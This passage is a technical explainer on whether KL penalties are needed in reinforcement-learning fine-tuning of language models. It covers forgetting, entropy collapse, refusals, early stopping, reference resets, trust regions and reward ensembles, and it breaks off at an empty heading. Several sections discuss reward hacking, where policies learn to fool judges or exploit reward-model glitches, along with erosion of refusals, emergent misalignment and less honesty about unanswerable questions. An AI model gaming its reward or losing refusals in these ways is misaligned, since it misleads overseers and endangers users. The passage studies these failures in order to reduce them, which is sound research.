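Even a program that grades every training problem correctly measures performance only on those problems. A model can learn to solve all of them while losing its ability in French, settling into one way of answering, or ceasing to refuse dangerous requests. Developers often credit the KL penalty with preventing such changes. For forgetting, where the experiments are most thorough, the way reinforcement learning gets its data explains most of the protection.

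### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks of existing skills, such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models lost old skills as they gained new ones, most sharply in mathematics.

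To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a task small enough to train to convergence. A small network first learned to sort handwritten digits into even and odd and to recognize items of clothing. It was then trained further on only the digits, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could score perfectly. Forgetting followed the same curve as a function of KL(π_ref‖π) on the digits, whichever training method was used. A quadratic in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. Lambert's lecture quotes the 96%, but the figure was 71% in the experiments with language models.

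Even if forgetting follows KL, a KL penalty may not be needed to limit it, since the GRPO models stayed close to the reference without one. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and at first these are responses that the starting model already tends to write. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model towards the responses in the dataset, even those it was unlikely to write. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network labels chosen to reach perfect accuracy with the least possible KL, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

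Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty itself in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), again with 0/1 rewards. They trained the supervised models on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the larger models, the table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points (a negative drop is an improvement).

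| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. With β = 0, the balance between gains and drops was similar for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Clipping can't explain this result, because it never took effect in these runs. In most cases, sampling from the current policy seems to have been enough to maintain that balance without the penalty. But the exception deserves some weight, because following instructions is closer than arithmetic to what preference optimization teaches.

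Chen and colleagues also found a looser link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. Supervised training of Qwen 1.5B on its own correct MMLU answers produced a KL of only 3.0 but lowered its performance on other tasks by 14.0 points, while GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and lowered it by 0.9 points. A developer therefore can't tell from the KL curve how much a model has forgotten, at least when comparing different tasks.

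The researchers explain the small losses under reinforcement learning with a simulation that uses bell curves. The target has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy has only one peak, it forgets slightly more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, because the whole peak has to move. If the policy starts with two, as a language model arguably does, reinforcement learning can shift one peak to the new task and leave the other in place. This protection weakened when they moved the new task further from the policy's starting peaks, so a model that has to learn something very unlike its present behavior may forget under reinforcement learning too.

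### Where forgetting remains a problem

Both studies used verifiable rewards, under which many policies tie for the top score. Training can stop at one close to the starting policy, because moving further doesn't raise the reward. A learned reward rarely produces exact ties. Some response nearly always scores slightly higher, so moving further can still raise the reward, and training on the policy's own responses only slows that movement. Ouyang and colleagues saw forgetting with a learned reward even when they used a penalty.

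The penalty is also a poor tool for protecting abilities that the training prompts don't use, because it compares the two models only on those prompts. If they are all in English, nothing in the penalty directly holds the model's French in place. The remedy that Ouyang and colleagues adopted adds another term to the objective:

γ·E[ ln π(x) ], averaged over pretraining text x

The added language-modeling term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Unlike the KL penalty, this term trains old abilities directly, as long as the added text draws on them. Lambert describes most such additions as scaffolding that developers add to stabilize one setup and remove in the next generation of models.

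Offline methods lack the protection against forgetting that comes from training on the current policy's own samples. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces only correct samples both drew responses from the current policy, and both caused little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model, learned from fixed responses by other models and caused more forgetting. SimPO also pushes down wrong answers, as GRPO does, so learning from mistakes does not explain why GRPO forgot less.

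Training on the starting model's own responses doesn't prevent forgetting if they aren't regenerated as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 1B on its own correct answers to MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model and 0.3 with GRPO. In the Qwen models they tested, generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting and took less compute than sampling at every step.

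The case for dropping the penalty in on-policy training therefore doesn't apply to DPO or SimPO on a fixed dataset. Keeping DPO's reference model doesn't guarantee protection either, because the DPO loss barely restrains responses outside the dataset. A KL penalty on the policy's own responses, or regular new samples, would address the problem more directly. Asynchronous reinforcement learning, which uses samples from slightly outdated policies, falls between on-policy training and training on a fixed dataset, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study it.

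### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a single token it is

H = −Σ p·ln p

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero if the model always picks the same token and 0.69 for an even choice between two. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy, because making a rewarded response more likely takes probability from the alternatives. Some of this is simply learning. In entropy collapse, the fall is so fast that the model stops trying new approaches before it has learned much.

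GRPO is especially vulnerable because it learns from differences in score within a group, so the reward provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same score. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 16 independent attempts will all get the same score in about 19% of groups. At a success rate of 99% or 1%, this happens in 85% of groups.

A small penalty early in training can slow the collapse. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models to answer questions about databases by writing queries, running them and correcting mistakes. On the small E4B model, they compared β = 0 throughout with a schedule that set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. With β = 0, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model kept improving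 past step 100. If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.40 would mean probabilities of about 86% and 14%, 0.20 would mean 95% and 5%, and 0.10 would mean 98% and 2%.

The scheduled run answered roughly 32 more of the 1,534 test questions correctly than the unpenalized run, a gain of about 2 points. With only one run of each kind, luck may account for part of the gap. The unpenalized run may also have had little else to restrain it. The team used asymmetric clipping, which lets a token's probability rise by up to 28% per round but fall by only 20%, so that rare successful responses can become more likely. These limits probably seldom mattered, because the team made a single pass over each batch and refreshed the sampling model after every update.

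Low entropy isn't always harmful. The larger Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, improved throughout training with the schedule, even though its entropy fell from 0.17 to between 0.02 and 0.08. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained only on mathematics got better at a coding benchmark as their entropy fell. Removing the penalty doesn't always cause a stall, either. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% on five sets of mathematics problems after GRPO with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

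*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports a more severe failure in small transformers trained to write a sequence of tokens and rewarded only if the whole sequence was right. For sequences of seven tokens, GRPO's final error rate was 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one. For eight tokens, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%, and for longer sequences GRPO without the penalty learned almost nothing.

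Kaddour's penalty, however, measured drift from the policy that had produced the current batch, which makes it a kind of trust region. The reference moved with the model, so the experiment did not test a fixed reference, but it does show why a trust region matters when rewards are rare. Kaddour made several updates on each batch, and early in training most groups contained only failures. Those groups gave no reward signal, but the penalty on them still pulled the policy back towards its state at the start of the batch. In a related test with eight tokens, GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7% when all groups whose attempts scored the same were left out.

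Developers who want to keep only the penalty's effect on diversity can use an entropy bonus. Writing out the penalty shows what they give up:

−β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·H(π) + β·E_π[ ln π_ref(y|x) ]

An entropy bonus, α·H(π), keeps the first term and drops the second, which favors text that is likely under the reference model. This may be enough with a reliable check, because nonsense fails it. It is riskier with a learned reward, since an entropy bonus alone didn't eliminate the gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment. Even the full penalty guarantees little diversity when β is small.

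### Refusals, honesty and calibration

There is little evidence on whether on-policy training protects refusals as it protects other abilities, though one might expect it to, since losing a refusal learned in safety training is a form of forgetting. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains on a learned reward with and without the penalty and then compares refusals, honesty and calibration. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks among the other tasks on which they measured forgetting, but the drops they report are averages over all of those tasks. A 10-point fall on one safety benchmark would lower a five-task average by only 2 points.

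The most relevant results on refusals come from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points. In two models that other teams had fine-tuned on worked solutions, it rose by 25 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserves safety.

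The effect differed between models, which the average does not show. On the largest benchmark, with 1,000 requests, a mathematics model's harmful-response rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0% after one of the training runs. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which had much more safety behavior to lose, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. This increase is small compared with the change in the supervised models, but it is well outside the sampling error.

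The researchers' runs used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001 and never zero, so they don't test removing the penalty. But a penalty that small can't have done much. At β = 0.0001, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^10,000. If the models stayed safe in these runs, the penalty probably wasn't the reason.

In their theory, if task success and safety are independent under the reference policy, the optimal policy is exactly as safe as the reference. Otherwise, the share of safe responses changes by at most √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the reference. A share can't change by more than 1, so this bound is useless once χ² reaches 1, which happens by the time the KL divergence reaches 0.69 nats. Independence is plausible for arithmetic but much less so for a reward model trained on helpfulness, which may score a detailed answer to a dangerous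 question above a refusal.

The KL penalty can also limit emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on subtly harmful advice also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad legal advice, 25.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A KL penalty towards the original model cut this to 2.2%, with similar reductions for medical and security advice. They also cite other work in which a little more training without the penalty let the misalignment spread, which is a reason for caution about schedules that end at β = 0.

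The penalty also blocked harmless learning. On arithmetic problems with redefined symbols, the model solved 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning but at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew.

Mixing in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples worked better. The team chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Misaligned answers after the legal training fell to 0.8%, and the model could still learn the new symbols. In a small test with GRPO on school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% with β = 0, 87.7% with β = 0.1, and 91.3% with no penalty and 5% harmless examples mixed in. This test measured how well the model learned but not how safely it behaved.

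Reinforcement learning can make a model less honest about unanswerable questions, because a reward for correct answers does not reinforce saying that a question has no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut refusals to answer unsolvable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making unsolvable problems 10% of the training data largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

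Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, has a similar weakness. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO made Qwen3-8B more accurate but raised its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362, as the model grew more confident even in wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on confidence, so it doesn't discourage confidence in wrong answers. An entropy bonus helps somewhat. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports less overconfidence with a bonus than with plain GRPO, and more when the researchers reversed the bonus to speed up entropy collapse. A KL penalty might help in the same way, since it contains an entropy term, but these results don't isolate its effect.

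### The reference model's faults

The KL penalty preserves the reference model's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. If the reward can't distinguish a harmful response from good ones, the optimal policy gives it as often as the reference model does. Even when the reward scores the harmful response lower, a heavy penalty can preserve it. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful response 5% of the time and the reward scores it one point below the others. A β of 0.1 nearly eliminates it, but a β of 10 reduces it only to 4.5%.

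*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the same point about training methods meant to reduce rare bad outputs. With a penalty in the objective, a policy close to the optimum can make those outputs rarer only by lowering its penalized reward. The paper used a penalty weight of 10 to make the effect visible. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the results were essentially the same as without a penalty.

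## Can early stopping or a moving reference replace the penalty?

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to one fixed reference model throughout training. A developer who drops it can instead stop training early, let the reference move with the policy, or limit only the size of each update.

### Stopping at the best checkpoint

Early stopping needs a measure of true quality that training doesn't optimize, such as human comparisons, a held-out benchmark or a much stronger judge. The developer scores saved checkpoints with that measure and keeps the best one. True quality changes slowly near its peak, so the developer only has to locate the peak roughly.

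Early stopping needs an evaluation signal that fails in different ways from the training reward. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies with rewards from reasoning judges, the policies learned to fool the gold judge as well, so the gold scores gave no reason to stop.

Noise affects the choice of checkpoint less than the win rate a team reports for it. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest measured win rate will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Choosing that checkpoint does no harm, since the others are no better, but the team needs to measure its win rate again on fresh prompts.

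Early stopping can only choose among the policies that the run passes through. That was enough in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the penalty itself acted like early stopping, but not on AlpacaFarm, where the best unpenalized checkpoint performed worse than the best penalized one.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) shows how to stop training in time without measuring true quality, provided the developer knows how wrong the proxy can be. The paper represents a policy as a vector that lists how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is the dot product of this vector and a vector of rewards. The possible policy vectors form a polytope, a flat-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners.

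At first, training on the proxy moves the policy straight in the direction of the proxy reward. When the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that side. After a turn, the true reward may start to fall while the proxy reward is still rising.

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and true reward vectors, and φ the angle between the next step and the proxy reward vector. The angle between the step and the true reward vector is then at most φ + θ. If that sum is no more than 90°, the step can't lower the true reward. This condition is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ, so the rule is to stop as soon as

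proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ)·‖R‖

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing the part that no policy can affect. For a single prompt, that part is the average reward over all responses.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, X, Y and Z, and training starts from a policy that gives each a third of the time. The proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2. The angle between the two reward vectors is 38°, and ‖R‖ is 2.16, so the threshold is 1.34. Training first moves the policy to 0% X, 40% Y and 60% Z, which raises the proxy reward by 2.16 per unit of distance. After that, it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing Y with Z, which gains 0.71 per unit. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops training. By then the average true reward has risen from 1.67 to 2.4. Without the rule, the policy would end up always giving Z, and the true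 reward would fall to 2.0.

The rule is pessimistic. If the proxy in this example were exactly right, a developer who allowed for an error of 38° would stop at the same point and get a true reward of 2.6 instead of 3. A developer who wrongly believed the error was at most 15° would not stop at all.

The guarantee covers every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. If the proxy gain per unit of distance falls as training proceeds, the rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case true reward on the path. If this ratio doesn't fall steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a decline in true reward.

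Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, and gave it the correct angle. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The rule prevented this in every case, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

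They also derive a penalty that doesn't use a reference policy. It subtracts tan(θ)·‖R‖ times the length of the part of the policy vector perpendicular to the proxy reward. The policy that maximizes this objective has the best worst-case true reward of all policies, not just those on one training path.

Neither method is practical for a language model yet. The policy vector would need an entry for every possible response, and nobody knows the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments or from the amount of data behind the reward. The angle also gives a response the model almost never writes as much weight as a common one. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the angle is 142° because of C, which the reference gives only 1% of the time. The rule can't guarantee anything when the angle is above 90°, although light training on that proxy did raise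 the true reward.

### Stopping at a fixed KL distance

A developer with no independent measure can stop training when the policy reaches a chosen KL distance. This rule is still a KL limit, so it has the same weaknesses as any other. Kwa and colleagues' glitch response and Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher both require only a small KL distance, so a policy could develop similar failures before training stopped.

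The right distance is also hard to choose, because the distance at which true quality peaks depends on the reward model, the data and the training algorithm. An average over prompts can hide large changes on a few of them. An average of 6 nats could mean 6 on every prompt, or 60 on one prompt in ten and none on the others.

### Resetting the reference

Resetting the reference keeps the penalty but lets the policy move further from its starting point. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the technique to ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. Training with verifiable rewards often stalled after a few hundred steps because the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference grew to outweigh the reward. ProRL therefore periodically resets the reference and the optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

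In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe such a run at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using β = 0.0001. Training had eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU hours. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 25.1 in science. The 54.8-point gain on logic puzzles partly reflects formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

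When the team extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores improved again. But later resets often coincided with new data, changes to the reward or more responses per prompt, so we can't tell how much the resets contributed to the gains. The team also reset the reference when validation scores stalled or fell, so they relied on the kind of independent measure that early stopping needs.

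The k3 estimator, which the team used, may explain how a penalty with β = 0.0001 could dominate training, even though 1,000 nats of drift would add only 0.1 points to the penalty. If the policy samples a token to which the reference assigns 10,000 times as much probability as the policy does, k3 is nearly 10,000 for that token, and the penalty is about one point before any averaging.

*Scaling Up RL* also argues against removing the penalty altogether, on the grounds that β = 0 suits base models that haven't yet learned to write out their reasoning, whereas this run started from a model that already could. In a comparison of GRPO runs, entropy fell sharply with β = 0. The small penalty, looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus each slowed the fall.

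### Why resets don't limit the total drift

The formula for the optimal policy shows where repeated resets lead. If the first round reaches its optimum,

π₁ ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β)

The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref·exp(2r/β)

After i rounds,

πᵢ ∝ π_ref·exp(i·r/β) = π_ref·exp( r/(β/i) )

This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty weight of β/i, so the effective weight approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

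The table shows four exact rounds at β = 2 in the example with responses A, B and C.

| Round | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.38 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.21 | 2.07 | −0.86 |

In each of the four rounds, the policy moves at most 0.17 nats from the current reference, and these moves add up to 0.46 nats. But the final policy is 2.21 nats from the original reference, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do. A developer who tracked only the KL from the current reference would miss this drift.

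In practice, training rounds don't reach their optimum, and the path the policy takes seems to affect the result. In the summarization experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The formula predicts that the two will match after about five resets. At that point their proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Waiting longer between resets also improved the trade-off between true reward and KL, but required more compute.

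*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why the path matters. Policy-gradient training can make the best response rarer even while the average reward rises. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, a decent one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 70%, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.73. In a simple softmax model, the gradient raises each response's score by its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.119 for the decent response and only 0.027 for the best. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the best response is less likely than before.

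Resetting the reference to the current policy between rounds can provably make training much faster. In one construction, the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six, but ordinary policy-gradient training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε to get within ε of the highest reward. A penalty towards the starting model doesn't fix this, because only a weak penalty allows that much improvement. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, which makes it easy to solve. For policies that adjust only a linear layer on top of fixed features, with rewards linear in the same features, the number of steps then grows roughly as 1/ε³.

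This theory assumes the trained reward is the real goal. If the reward has a flaw, the "optimal" response may be one that exploits it, like C in the table, and by the theorem, resets reach that response efficiently. The result is therefore encouraging for verifiable rewards but a reason for caution with learned ones.

### Moving the reference in DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues move the reference during DPO in a method called TR-DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends their weights at every step:

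new reference = α·policy + (1 − α)·old reference

With α = 0.6, the original model's share of the reference falls to 1% after five steps, so the reference follows the policy closely.

"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" proposes that TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, helps because DPO's loss flattens as the policy separates the two responses in a pair. If the probabilities of both responses are already falling, a flat loss makes the fall hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference resets the measured separation to zero, where the loss is steeper. In a version of Rafailov and colleagues' tree simulation, TR-DPO lowered the probability of paths outside the data, whereas DPO raised it.

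With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The TR-DPO team took the DPO figure from another team's paper and reproduced that paper's setup, so small differences in training may account for some of the gap. On summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, hard updates beat DPO 49.4% to 41.0%, with the remaining comparisons tied, but soft updates lost 40.0% to 47.8%. At 12 billion parameters, both versions lost narrowly. Ackermann and colleagues also tried TR-DPO on summarization, and its win rate was within two points of DPO's for all four models.

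Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared quality at equal KL distances from the original model, using GPT-4's ratings of responses to 150 provocative prompts. Fixed and moving references did about equally well close to the original model. As the distance grew, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and a moving one reached a higher peak. A moving reference can therefore let the model move further from the original before quality falls, but the developer still has to find where that happens.

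### Limiting each update

A developer can also keep only a trust region, as most runs with β = 0 do. Write μ for the policy that wrote the samples, ρ = π/μ for the probability ratio of a sampled token, and A for the token's advantage, meaning how much better the response scored than expected. PPO then maximizes the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

With ε = 0.2, the limit is a 20% rise in probability for a token in a good response and a 20% fall for a token in a bad one. Clipping doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction, so training can still correct them.

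In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which PPO clips, is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, even though only about 1% of the probability has moved. PPO allows a common token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is 0.81, but that change moves 19% of the probability.

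The problem is worse when the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities for the same token, as they did in Ivison and colleagues' runs. The ratio for rare tokens then varies widely even before training has changed the model.

IcePop, which GLM-5's developers used, addresses this disagreement directly by masking the affected tokens (setting their gradients to zero). Lambert groups it with a similar limit in Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes because both mask gradients instead of clipping them.

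Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which masks a token only if the update is pushing its probability further from the sampling policy's and the estimated divergence between the two policies at that position exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest version estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone, as |π − μ|. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes this as limiting the absolute change in probability, whereas PPO limits the relative change. With δ = 0.1, DPPO would allow the change to the rare token above and block further movement of the common one. When Qi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it learned faster and more stably with DPPO than with GRPO on a set of competition mathematics problems.

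The theory behind trust regions promises improvement only for very small steps. For a response of T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that

actual gain ≥ predicted gain − 2ξT(T − 1)·D²

where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 tokens, D = 0.001 makes the subtracted term about 2, which is more than the reward can change. D would have to be about 0.0001 to bring that term down to 0.02. The gain is also a gain in the trained reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing about true quality if that reward is wrong.

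Trust regions also don't limit the total drift from the reference, and even tiny steps add up quickly in a long response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.37 under the reference, so the reference produces it about once in 10^43 tries. Suppose also that every update raises each token's probability by 1%, far less than PPO's 20% or a DPPO threshold of 0.1 would allow. After 99 updates, each token has a probability of about 0.99, and the policy produces the response about 40% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at least 39 nats. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs used PPO's clipping throughout, and their true reward still peaked and fell.

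### One penalty for both kinds of drift

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, treat the two restraints as a pair of KL penalties. Write π₀ for the original reference, πₜ for the current policy and w for a number between 0 and 1. The next policy maximizes

E[A] − β·[ w·KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − w)·KL(π‖πₜ) ]

Using two KL penalties, one towards π₀ with weight w and one towards πₜ with weight 1−w, is equivalent to using a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to π₀^w·πₜ^(1−w). The blend moves as the policy improves, but π₀ always keeps its weight w in the blend.

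In a test on helpfulness, ordinary PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. PPO with both penalties won 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with it. Compared directly with ordinary PPO, the unclipped version won 58.5% of the time and the clipped version 60.4%. Both versions also earned more reward than ordinary PPO at the same KL distance, and the advantage grew with distance.

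How far such a policy can drift follows from their formula for the optimum. If each round is exact, then apart from a constant,

ln(πₜ₊₁/π₀) = (1 − w)·ln(πₜ/π₀) + r/β

Repeating this leads to ln(π/π₀) = r/(wβ), the optimum under a fixed penalty of weight wβ. For rewards between 0 and 1, this policy is never more than 1/(wβ) nats from π₀. With β = 2 and w = 0.5, the policy in the A, B and C example would settle at the second row of the table, with a true reward of 0.23. With plain resets (w = 0), it would keep moving until it always gave C.

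The method therefore keeps a fixed anchor, but a weaker one, with weight wβ instead of β. Any advantage over an ordinary penalty of that weight must come from the path training takes.

### What each method bounds

Only early stopping on an independent measure adds information about true quality, and developers can combine it with any of the other methods.

| Method | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
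|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on an independent measure | Decline past the best checkpoint | Whether another path would have been better, and any damage the measure misses |
| Angle-based stopping | Worst-case true reward along the path | The angle itself, which nobody knows for a language model |
| Stopping at a fixed KL | Total drift, on average over prompts | Whether quality holds up within that distance |
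| Reference resets, including TR-DPO | Drift in each round, if the penalty works | Total drift |
| PPO clipping and DPPO | Incentive to move further in one update | Total drift, and errors in the reward |
| IcePop | Influence of tokens on which the two programs disagree | Total drift, and errors in the reward |
| Paired KL penalties | Drift per round and in total, for a bounded reward | Errors in the reward within that distance |

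## Can reward ensembles replace the penalty?

Trust regions, reference resets and paired KL penalties all leave errors in the reward uncorrected. With a reward ensemble, the developer targets those errors directly by training several reward models and trusting a high score only where they agree. Ensembles have allowed a much weaker KL penalty, but they haven't reliably made the penalty unnecessary, because reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

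### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores r₁, …, r_k from k reward models into one reward:

Mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

Worst case: min(r₁, …, r_k)

Variance-penalized: m − λ·s², where s² is the variance of the k scores

Suppose three reward models score a long answer and a short answer to the same question.

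| | Long answer | Short answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three models | 5, 4, 0 | 2.5, 2, 1.5 | |
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.00 | Long |
| Worst case | 0.00 | 1.50 | Short |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.1 | 2.53 | 1.98 | Long |
| Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.92 | Short |

With the mean, high scores from two models can outweigh a low score from a third. The mean also gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If one model in five scores a glitch response at 10,000 and the others score it at 0, the mean is still 2,000, while the lowest score is 0. The variance penalty can lower the reward too much. Scores of 2, 2 and 8 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so with λ = 0.5 the combined reward is 0, which is lower than all three scores.

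The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 3 points to both of the third model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lowest scores become 3 for the long answer and 2 for the short one, so the rule now picks the long answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

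Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β·ln( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) )

The formula describes an adversary who shifts weight towards the lowest scores but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. It gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β). In the example, it ranks the long answer higher at β = 5 and the short one higher at β = 1.

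For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. Under that choice, a developer who weakens the penalty must also be more pessimistic, and at β = 0 only the lowest score counts. But greater pessimism magnifies noise in the variance estimate. At β = 0.05, λ is 10, so a variance of 0.1 lowers the score by a full point, and with five reward models the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. The paper keeps the KL penalty throughout and reports no experiments.

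Reward uncertainty also exposes a problem with reading the penalized objective as Bayesian inference. If exp(r/β) is treated as the likelihood, averaging it over an uncertain reward adds a bonus of s²/(2β) to a normally distributed score with variance s². Uncertainty would then count in a response's favor, whereas a developer worried about overoptimization wants it to count against the response.

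### What pessimism guarantees

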